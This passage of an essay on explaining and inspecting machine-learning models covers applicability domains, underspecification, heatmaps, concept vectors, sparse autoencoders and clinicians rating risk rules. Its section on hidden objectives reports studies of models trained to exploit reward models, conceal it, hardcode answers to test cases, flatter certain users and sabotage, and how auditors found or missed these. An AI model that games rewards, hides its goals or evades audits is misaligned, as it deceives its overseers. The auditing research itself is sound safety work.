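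An explanation meant to show a model's scope has to include more than the curves. It needs the number of training patients at each value, error bars, how the data code missing and normal values, and the model's error in different groups of patients. Caruana and colleagues planned to include some of this in deployment, with a histogram of the data next to each curve and links to pages on how staff measure the input and what its normal range is.

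Experts still need the histogram because error bars don't show where the data ends. The pneumonia study's error bars come from 100 refitted models, all of which are flat past the oldest patient, so the error bar at age 120 would be no wider than the one at 106. Their predictions agree there because the models were built the same way, so the agreement is not evidence about 120-year-olds.

### Rules for where a model works

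Patient counts show where data are scarce, but a model can also do badly on a large group, for example because the outcome depends on something nobody recorded. To find such groups, an expert needs the model's errors on test data. Each error is for a single case, so the expert also needs a description of the cases in which errors are large or small.

In *Identifying domains of applicability of machine learning models for materials science*, Sutton, Boley and colleagues (2020) wrote such descriptions as short rules. They studied three models that predict the stability of crystalline oxides of aluminium, gallium and indium, which are candidates for the transparent conductors in touch screens and solar cells. The models had almost the same average error, at 14.2, 14.1 and 14.7 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per metal atom. All three seemed too inaccurate for choosing the most stable crystal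 structure, because too many individual errors were above 24.9 meV per metal atom, half the average energy gap between the two most stable structures.

Their method, subgroup discovery, searches through combinations of simple conditions for the group with the greatest

impact = coverage × (average error overall − average error in the group)

where coverage is the share of cases that the group contains. Multiplying by coverage keeps the search from settling on a tiny group. If a model is wrong about 10 percent of patients, a group with 5 percent of the patients and no errors has an impact of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A group with half the patients and an error rate of 6 percent has an impact of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the search prefers it.

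For one of the models, the search produced a rule with three conditions: the repeating unit of the crystal has at least 50 atoms, the angle between its two longest edges is at most 98.83 degrees, and the average distance between aluminium and neighbouring oxygen atoms is at most 2.06 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The rule covers 44 percent of the materials. Within that group, the average error is 7.6, compared with 14.2 overall, and 1.7 percent of errors are above the 24.9 limit, compared with 12.8 percent overall. These figures imply an average error of about 19 for the remaining materials, with more than a fifth of the errors above the limit. A chemist who knew only the overall average would trust the model too much on those remaining materials and too little on the ones the rule covers.

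The other two models had different domains and improved less, with average errors of 11.7 and 10.2 within their groups. A fourth, deliberately crude model had no useful domain. Its error was 65.5 overall and 60.2 in the best group the search found.

A search over many rules will always find a group of materials for which the model looks accurate in the data searched. Sutton and colleagues therefore searched 500 test materials and measured the error on the other 100, and did this six times so that each material was held out once. The search found the rule for the first model in four of the six runs.

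The models used up to 1,400 technical inputs, which would have made the rules unreadable, so the researchers wrote the rules in terms of the crystal's shape and composition. One rule excluded crystals whose repeating unit is much longer than it is wide, which led the researchers to a fault in one model's design, which accounted only for atoms within 10 ångströms of each other. When they raised this distance to 30 ångströms, more than the length of the longest unit, the condition about elongated shapes disappeared from the rule.

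The same search finds groups in which a model fails if the sign of the difference is reversed. *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models* (Panapitiya and Saldanha, 2023) also proposes using domains with high errors to guide improvements to the model. In medicine, weighting by coverage then becomes a problem because it can hide failures in small groups. Suppose the model is wrong for 10 percent of patients overall but for 60 percent of those with a rare disease, who make up 1 percent of the total. The impact of that group is only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so a large group with slightly raised errors would rank above it.

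Sutton and colleagues let users change the weight on coverage, but small groups produce more false alarms. If the overall error rate is 10 percent, a group of 20 patients has about a 1.1 percent chance of containing six or more errors by luck. A search through a thousand such groups would find about eleven with an error rate of at least 30 percent, even if the model were equally good for everyone. This makes the check on separate data even more important when searching for failures. No search of this kind can find a group that is missing from the test data.

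### Equally accurate models on new data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* how little we may learn from test data about a model's behaviour elsewhere. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that work differently but do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The earlier comparisons of equally accurate models concerned their explanations, while this paper examines their behaviour on new data.

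Their simplest example is the standard model of an epidemic, which has two parameters. β is the number of people whom one infected person infects per day when nobody is immune, and D is the number of days for which that person stays infectious. At the start of an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so early case counts cannot tell them apart. With R = βD, the share of the population infected at the peak is

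1 − (1 + ln R) / R

which is 30 percent for the first pair of values and less than 5 percent for the second. Here inspection helps, because an epidemiologist can compare D with what laboratories know about how long patients remain infectious. D'Amour and colleagues note that modellers who advise governments use outside data in this way.

Reading the model helps much less in their genetic example. They built 1,000 linear scores that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together in clusters, so each score used a different representative of each cluster. The scores did about equally well on British test subjects. On people with other backgrounds, their performance varied far more, and a score's rank in the British test barely predicted its rank in the other group (correlation 0.135). An expert can see every weight in a linear score but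 can't tell from the weights which variant in a cluster affects eye pressure and which ones only occur with it.

Neural networks that differ only in their random starting values can perform differently on unfamiliar kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. The networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks had nearly the same calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from the new camera type, but chance would not readily explain the difference in variation (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions, accuracy for one skin type seemed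 to depend on the random start, but the researchers call that result exploratory.

They distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data are misleading. One network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. Any accurate model trained on those images would tend to use the ink, so inspecting one of them would reveal the fault in all. Underspecified models fail in different ways, so the expert has to inspect the model again whenever the developers retrain it, even on the same data.

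Inspecting a model cannot show how doctors at a new hospital treat their patients. An expert who suspects that treatment caused the drop in risk above a creatinine level of 5 has to ask the new hospital when its doctors start treatment, and may decide from the answer that the curve does not apply there. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical models in the clinical settings and populations where they will be used, and the X-ray networks that lost accuracy at other hospitals support that advice.

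### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

If outside data are not yet available, an expert might still hope to predict from a model's inner workings how it will behave on such data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Each network learned to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid, and two rules fitted the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it opens. The string "(())" satisfies both rules, while "))((" satisfies only the counting rule. The training data contained no strings that satisfy only the counting rule, so a network could learn either rule.

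Each of the 270 networks classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. On 1,000 new strings for which the rules give different answers, some networks accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected nearly all of them. Another 18 networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone. These networks cannot have used that shortcut on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones, so no test on familiar data would have exposed it.

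Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the nesting rule inside the networks, using only familiar strings. A Transformer contains attention heads, components that weight each position in the string when the network computes its answer. In some heads, the weights separated the positions at which closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all the others. The researchers predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule on new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head did. But 32 percent of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the absence of one was weaker evidence of how a network would treat new strings than its presence.

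The prediction from attention heads also had an AUC of 0.85 on networks not used to develop it. Training settings, such as the number of layers, predicted better, with an AUC of 0.95. But for settings that were new to the predictor, the training settings were hardly better than chance (0.54), while the attention heads still reached 0.73. In a second experiment, on 79 networks that turn English statements into questions, a similar sign had an AUC of 0.76.

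The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues evened out the attention weights, networks with one kind of head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with another, more common kind followed it more often, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. In the experiment with English questions, the same intervention made almost no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can be useful for prediction without being part of the mechanism, much as red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers.

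In the same study, evening out the weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but substantially changed the answers to new strings, and the two effects were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.24). This result is more worrying for an inspector. Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by disabling the part of the network it describes and watching what changes. If they do so only on familiar data, they may dismiss a part that controls what the network does on other data.

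The study shows that internal features can predict behaviour on unseen data under favourable conditions. Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules in advance and could test these features against hundreds of networks whose behaviour on new strings they had already measured. They expect the method to be harder to use on larger models and on tasks without known rules. A hospital usually has only one model, and nobody can list the rules it might follow on another hospital's patients.

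## Inspecting neural networks through their internal features

The inputs of an image or language model mean little on their own. A physician can object to a curve for urea but not to a curve for one pixel, because the same pixel may show lung in one X-ray and the edge of the film in the next. Words are easier to judge, but their meaning still depends on the sentence around them.

Shen and colleagues raised this problem for single decisions. They asked whether an explanation of why a system marks certain cells as cancerous should show similar images, which may expose other patients' data, or first summarise the image as concepts that people understand. The same problem arises for global explanations, which must cover all inputs at once, so researchers first need units that an expert can recognise and judge. They have looked for such units by grouping the explanations of many single decisions,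 testing concepts that people name in advance, and extracting features from the network's internal activity.

### Grouping heatmaps into strategies

A heatmap is a local explanation that colours each pixel by its contribution to one output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed heatmaps by passing the output back through the model layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance R among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

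R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 6 and unit i supplied two thirds of its input, unit i receives 4. The pixels' final scores add up to the model's output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both were good at recognising horses. The heatmaps of a neural network covered the horse and rider, but those of an older type of classifier were brightest in the lower left corner, where some pictures had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's confidence fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from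 car to horse.

They found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a whole dataset. They therefore automated most of the work:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a method that also produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues.
4. Look for large gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, which suggest clearly separate groups, and show those groups to a person.

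This produced four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. These were presumably separate groups because the method compares where the bright areas lie, and the tag's position depends on the picture's shape.

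The method also found a fault in the neural network that had looked sound. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other pictures. For aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes in the benchmark.

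A heatmap shows which pixels are important, but not which of their properties matters. If a classifier relied on the overall colour of a photograph, the heatmap would not highlight any particular region. Even when it does highlight a specific cue, such as the left-or-right marker on an X-ray, someone still has to recognise that the cue is irrelevant.

### Testing concepts that people name

An expert who already suspects a particular cue can test for it directly with a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). To test whether the network detects collapsed lungs by relying on chest tubes, the expert runs some X-rays with tubes and some random X-rays through it and records the activations, the numbers that the units in one chosen layer produce. The expert then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.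 The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for X-rays with tubes.

The next step is to measure how the network's score for "collapsed lung" changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the layer's activations for X-ray x, and h is the part of the network from that layer to the score. The test result is the share of collapsed-lung X-rays for which S(x) is positive. A share of 90 percent would mean that making the activations more "tube-like" raises the score for nearly all of these X-rays. Even a meaningless direction gives some result, so Kim and colleagues repeat the test with different random images and check that the concept's result differs from those of random directions.

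They tried the method on a network that graded diabetic eye disease. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the test showed that its score for mild disease depended on a sign that doctors associate with moderate disease. A doctor who saw this wanted the network to give that sign less weight. This is close to what Shen and colleagues hoped for, because the expert could describe the fault in medical terms.

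The reported share counts only the direction of the effect, so a concept that raises every score by a tiny amount gets 100 percent. The examples can also mislead the inspector. If all the X-rays with tubes came from portable scanners, the vector would partly represent the scanner, and the inspector would attribute the scanner's effect to the tube.

The bigger limitation is that somebody has to think of the concept before testing for it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) object in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that such methods fit a network's internals to ideas the researchers already had, which doesn't help when the network does something nobody expected. For example, few people would have thought to test a horse classifier for source tags before seeing the heatmaps.

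### Extracting features and tracing their effects

Marks and colleagues wanted units that nobody has to name in advance. A single neuron in a language model is rarely suitable because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

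Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model, each v_i is a fixed direction, and f_i(x) is how strongly feature i is active. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the features do not reproduce. Training keeps the error small while penalising the use of many features at once, so most of the f_i are zero for any given text. For Pythia-70M, a small language model, each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as x has numbers.

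The features come without names. To interpret one, a person reads the passages in which it is most active and looks at which words become more or less likely when it is switched off. Raters hired by Marks and colleagues found features much easier to interpret than neurons.

The researchers then measured which features matter for a particular behaviour. The effect of a feature on a measure m, such as the log-odds that a biography describes a nurse, is

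effect = m(with the feature set to zero) − m(as normal)

If the log-odds fall from 2.0 to 0.5 when a feature for female pronouns is set to zero, the effect is −1.5. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from the slope of m with respect to each feature. These estimates were poor in the early layers, and they improved them by averaging the slope over ten points between the feature's two values. They kept the features with large effects, used the same method to estimate how strongly those features affect one another, and drew the result as a graph, which they call a circuit.

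One circuit concerns sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees have", in which the verb must agree with "girls" rather than the nearer "teacher". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural. Others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and carry the information about the subject across it. A third set makes the matching verb form more likely. A linguist could follow and criticise this account.

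To check how much of the behaviour a circuit C explains, the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values and calculated

faithfulness = [ m(C) − m(nothing) ] / [ m(whole model) − m(nothing) ]

where m(nothing) is the result when every part has its average value. About 100 features and error terms were enough to explain most of Pythia's performance on such sentences, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. For Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. These results ignore the first third of each circuit, because the early layers mostly deal with specific words and the test sentences contained different ones.

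The circuits that the researchers read and described were smaller, with 86 parts for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21. The readable account of how each model makes its verbs agree therefore covers about a fifth of the model's performance. Faithfulness again conflicts with brevity, here for one rule of English grammar in two fairly small models.

### The profession classifier

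Marks and colleagues also tested whether a person could use such features to repair a model. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning about profession, gender, or both.

They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, and traced the features each one used. They judged 55 of 67 features for Pythia and 43 of 46 for Gemma irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set these features to zero and refitted the last step of each classifier on the same biased biographies. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "worst group" in the table is whichever of these four the classifier got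 right least often.

| Classifier | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Removed, then refitted | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The original Pythia classifier was mostly detecting gender, since its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time. After the repair, they matched it 52 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features changed almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which features were removed. The researchers also chose features automatically, using the gender labels in the balanced data to find the ones most responsible for detecting gender. For Pythia, the automatic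 choice matched the human choice in overall accuracy (88.5 percent) but was less accurate on the worst group (62.9 percent). For Gemma, it was somewhat more accurate than the human choice on both measures.

No analysis of the training biographies could have separated gender from profession, because a rule based on pronouns and a rule based on job descriptions would both classify every person in that data correctly. As with the question of whether asthma is dangerous or harmless, the missing information had to come from outside the data, in this case from a person who knew that a pronoun does not qualify someone for nursing.

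Gender acted as an unobserved confounder in this experiment. It affected the pronouns in the text and correlated with the label because of how the researchers had selected the biographies, but the classifier had no separate variable for it. In the stricter terms used for the pneumonia data, selection caused this correlation. Either way, a reader of the features could see that the model relied on something that would fail once male nurses appeared.

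The experiment is weaker evidence that an expert would discover such a problem unprompted. Marks and colleagues had created the bias and judged the features themselves, so they knew what they might find. The critique *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* also shows that the task was too easy. With pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" deleted from the biased biographies, a classifier trained on an early layer of Pythia scored 93.7 percent overall and 89.2 percent on the worst group, about the same as the full procedure. The same approach scored 86.5 percent overall on the layer that Marks and colleagues had used.

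The critique also reports that most of the benefit came from features that do little more than recognise individual words. Removing only the 10 features closest to the input gave 85.6 percent overall and 72.3 percent for the worst group, compared with 84 percent and 58.5 percent for removing only the other 45. The critique attributes this to the choice of test and does not conclude that the method is bad.

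A list of features can show an inspector a problem that nobody had in mind, while deleting words works only if someone already knows that gender is the problem. But the feature method may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it could fail where the irrelevant signal is tone or topic. Shan and Mueller go a little further in the later *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reporting that removing selected features from the larger Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotypes about professions while leaving the model able to recognise demographic groups from names.

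### Physicians and image classifiers

In medicine, physicians should judge the features. DeGrave and colleagues, who had earlier exposed flaws in the COVID-19 detectors, had dermatologists do this for five classifiers of skin-lesion photographs in *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers* (2023). For each classifier, a generative model altered photographs to make the classifier rate them as more or less likely to show cancer. The dermatologists then compared the versions and described what had changed.

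The dermatologists' descriptions served the same purpose as feature labels in a language model. They showed that the classifiers relied partly on things dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion, but also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance has no specific location in an image, so a heatmap would be unlikely to reveal it.

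This is better evidence for Shen and colleagues' claim than the biographies are, because the readers were experts in the subject and the researchers had not planted the faults. However, altering an image can change several properties at once, such as the colour of the lesion and of the skin around it. The dermatologists can describe both changes without knowing which one affected the classifier's output. Changing one property at a time would show which one did.

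*Mechanistic Understanding and Validation of Large AI Models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more automatic approach. For each unit in a network, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and passes them to a second model that places images and text in a common space. Images of a ruler end up near the word "ruler", so an inspector can type a word and find the units that respond to it, or list the units that match no expected concept.

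SemanticLens was applied to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, irregular borders, uneven colour, large diameter and change over time, known as the ABCDE rule. SemanticLens checks how well the network's units match this kind of list, finds units linked to spurious signals, and shows the training images behind them. This saves the expert from looking at thousands of units, but the expert then depends on how accurately a second model labels them. If that model confuses a harmless mole with a melanoma, it will mislabel some units.

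### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers have tested methods for inspecting language models by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. The best-known case is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic and collaborators. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make systematic errors, and the researchers trained a chatbot to exploit these errors and conceal that it was doing so. For example, if the chatbot had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it would add chocolate even where it didn't belong.

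Four teams who did not know the chatbot's hidden objective then investigated it. Three could examine the chatbot's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the chatbot messages and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing answers.

The result suggests that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind. The three teams that could look inside the model could also read its training data, which contained documents about the reward models' errors. The comparison also included only four teams. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replica of the model with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test auditing methods on it.

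In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator and could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

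The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. That tool used a helper model to write many text openings for the model under study to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped somewhat when the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, but they made results slightly worse when that training was stronger.

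Features did help with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw features about regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. With two of the tools that worked only through prompts, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16.

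In a second case, a model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried an impossible task. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis against the evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one. An expert who reads a curve in a risk model also has to think of the right hypothesis, but has far fewer possibilities to consider.

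These results may understate what internal features can do, because the investigator was a small model by 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better models to use the tools more effectively. The results may also be too favourable, because the researchers deliberately trained each behaviour into the model, and such training tends to leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops gradually.

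Summaries can also hide evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that an automated auditor's overall report identified one of three sabotaging models, while a person who also read the most suspicious conversations identified all three.

### Wrong labels and missing parts

A person or a model labels a feature by summarizing some examples, and the label can be wrong. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently, and that the best label may depend on the task. The examples in which a feature is most active can also misrepresent what it does elsewhere. Suppose a feature responds strongly to "ward" and "patient" and weakly to "she". Its top examples would all be about hospitals, so an inspector would label it "nursing" and keep it, which would also keep part of the gender signal.

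One safeguard is to test a feature's effects as well as what activates it, because a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. Some attention heads in the bracket networks did this.

Another problem is the error term. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that it accounted for between 1 and 15 percent of the variance in Pythia's activations. Even a small error can hide a serious fault, since the surrogate that missed a model's worst fault left only 4 percent of the variance unexplained. Removing the error terms from the main path that carries information between the layers also severely reduced the model's performance.

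Marks and colleagues include the errors in their circuits, so a reader can see that part of an effect passes through something unlabelled, and roughly how large that part is. This is more honest than leaving the errors out, but the expert still does not know what they contain. An expert who finds no gender feature can conclude only that there is none among the labelled parts.

### Models without a fixed use

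A dermatologist can call colour balance irrelevant because the classifier has one task, but a general-purpose language model may both translate contracts and summarise patients' notes. Marks and colleagues removed gender features from the profession classifier. Gender has no place in deciding whether someone is a nurse, but a model that translates the same biography into French needs it to choose between "infirmier" and "infirmière". The feature that is a fault in the classifier is therefore necessary for translation, although its label and its effect on the activations may be identical in both.

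We can't say whether a feature of such a model is relevant until we know what the model is for. NIST likewise defines validation in terms of a specific intended use. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that calculating the value of any explanation requires knowing which actions the user can choose from, what the user is uncertain about, how likely each possibility is, and how good or bad each action would be in each case. If the decision is unclear, they suggest considering a whole class of decisions and looking at the worst case. Specifying the decision is manageable when a physician is deciding on a biopsy, but nobody can list every decision that people will make with a chatbot.

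There is also no single domain expert to ask. A physician can judge the features that matter for a diagnosis but probably not those that matter for a contract. Limits of applicability are hard to state too, because almost any text is a possible input. Shen and colleagues list certifying such limits as an unsolved problem, and also ask whether developers could restrict a system to its permitted uses. Their example is a drug-discovery model that someone might use to design biochemical weapons. Both uses rely on the same chemical knowledge, so a list of the model's features would not distinguish them.

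One option is to inspect the model for a particular use. Marks and colleagues turned general language models into classifiers of professions, then judged 67 or 46 features, depending on the model, against one question. A hospital could similarly ask its doctors to review the features that affect how a model sorts referral letters. The doctors would need to do a new review if the hospital began using the model for discharge summaries.

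The other way is to look for behaviour that would be unacceptable in almost any use, as the audits for hidden objectives do. Some of this behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. One model in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped to find this. The autoencoder tool, for instance, examined the model's activity on 50 general prompts, so it may miss a feature that becomes active only for certain users. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation did help. It produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and from this the investigator learned whom to impersonate.

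## What human experts notice and what they miss

Most tests of human readers use models that do a single task, such as predicting deaths in intensive care or telling dog breeds apart. Even with these models, people find hidden faults under some conditions and miss them under others. The experiments test two of the premises behind Shen and colleagues' claim: that the expert sees the trace of a fault as odd, and that the expert can tell what caused it.

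### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, turned an intensive-care model into a questionnaire. They fitted boosted trees to the records of 24,508 patients at a Boston hospital, predicting death in hospital from 17 inputs such as age, heart rate and blood tests. They then converted the paths through the trees into about 2,000 rules. One rule might cover patients over 75 with very low blood pressure and a poor coma score. Finally, a regression that penalises weights set most of the rules' weights to zero, leaving 126 rules.

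Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated every rule. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges of the patients who met it, next to those of all patients, but not how many of the patients who met it had died. They judged on a five-point scale how much belonging to that group would lower or raise the risk of death. The task took them about 41 minutes on average.

Gennatas and colleagues averaged the ratings, ranked the rules by perceived risk, and ranked them again by actual death rate. The disagreement for each rule is

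ΔRank = rank by death rate − rank by the clinicians' average rating

Overall, the clinicians judged risk well. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by the clinicians' risk ratings, the death rate rose from each group to the next. They then examined the twelve rules where the clinicians' ranking differed most from the ranking in the data, six in each direction. In the most extreme case, the clinicians ranked the risk 49 places higher than it ranked in the data.

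One of the twelve concerned patients with very low coma scores. A low score normally means a patient barely responds and is gravely ill, so the clinicians expected many deaths, but fewer died. This happened because staff cannot assess the responsiveness of a patient with a breathing tube, and the database gave all such patients the lowest possible score. Gennatas and colleagues confirmed this with the team that maintains the database and used a later release to separate patients with a tube from those without. Of 6,493 patients with a tube, 19 percent died, compared with 28 percent of the 1,236 patients who scored below 8 without one. About 20 percent of the two groups combined died, so a model given only the recorded score will underestimate the danger of a real coma.

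Two other rules exposed the filled-in oxygen values that caused the sudden drop in risk Chang and colleagues found. In these records, 54 percent of patients had the average, 332.6, instead of a measurement. One rule applied to patients above about 337 and the other to patients above about 342. Clinicians expected these patients to do well because a high value means the lungs are working, but more of them died than expected. Nearly all the patients without a measurement had no breathing tube, and the filled-in average put them just below the cutoffs. About 60 percent of the patients above the cutoffs had a tube. Above 337, 13 percent of patients with a tube died, compared with 4.6 percent of those without.

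None of the fifteen clinicians discovered either fault. They supplied expectations, and the researchers calculated and investigated the gaps. The researchers also had a hint about the oxygen values, because Caruana and Tan had told them that filling in missing values with the average could mislead a model.

A ranking of inputs would have hidden the oxygen problem. The oxygen value was the most important input for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings, so the model and the clinicians would have seemed to agree, even though the model used it as a proxy for having a breathing tube and the clinicians used it to assess the lungs. Such rankings are still popular. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave a global ranking by Shapley values 4.5 out of 5, the highest score of any explanation they saw. The score measures how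 much they liked the ranking, and they did not have to find a fault with it.

### When the clinicians were wrong

Of the twelve widest disagreements, three pointed to faults in the data and six came from the clinicians' own errors. The clinicians overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients otherwise in fairly good health. They also underestimated the danger of high urea and high bilirubin, a substance that builds up when the liver fails, although published studies had linked both to death. The last three rules combined a slow heart rate with a reduced coma score, and again fewer patients died than the clinicians expected. Those groups include the lowest coma category, so patients with breathing tubes may explain these gaps too.

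Published research can correct some of these errors. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) describes a global explanation of a risk model with 301 rules, which lets experts check whether the model includes the risk factors known from the literature. A check like this could have corrected the clinicians' error about urea. It would have helped less with the coma scores, because researchers who used the database had largely ignored how it coded them.

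Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether removing the disputed rules improved the model. They fitted it to 70 percent of the original records, from 2001 to 2008. Removing disputed rules made it less accurate on the other 30 percent. But removing the most disputed rules made it more accurate on the same patients' data after the database team had rebuilt some variables, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. On both sets, its accuracy fell again when it kept only the 53 least disputed rules. A model limited to rules with little dispute also needed about 400 patients to reach its best accuracy on the rebuilt data, compared with about 800 for the full set of rules.

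All of these patients came from one hospital, so the experiment does not show whether the clinicians' ratings would help a model work at another. Dropping disputed rules is also crude, because it discards accurate information about urea and bilirubin along with the errors. Correcting the coma scores would presumably work better, once someone knows they are wrong.

### Asking before showing

Hiding the death rates probably mattered a great deal, because experts can usually find a reason for an answer they have already seen. A clinician who reads that only 20 percent of patients with the lowest coma scores died might attribute this to patients still sedated after planned surgery and not look further. If clinicians first have to say how such a score affects the risk, and answer that it greatly raises it, they will notice that the death rate contradicts their answer.

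Committing first also gives every rule a measure of surprise, including rules that nobody would have remarked on. The researchers could then combine the answers of many clinicians. In one version of their method, the penalty on the weight of rule k is proportional to

|ΔRank_k| / SD_k

where SD_k is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. A rule that contradicts the clinicians therefore keeps more of its weight if they also disagreed with one another. No comparison group saw the death rates first, however, so the experiment does not measure how much the order matters.

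*Incorporating Shape Knowledge into Regression Models* (2024) recommends the opposite order. The expert first studies the curves of an unconstrained model and then states what shape each should have, such as always rising or staying below a limit. The developer refits the model with these constraints, and they repeat the process until the expert sees nothing wrong. Looking first helps the expert notice strange behaviour where data are sparse, which few people would think to rule out in advance. But the only check is the expert's judgement, so an expert who shared the clinicians' mistaken beliefs about urea would build them into the model.

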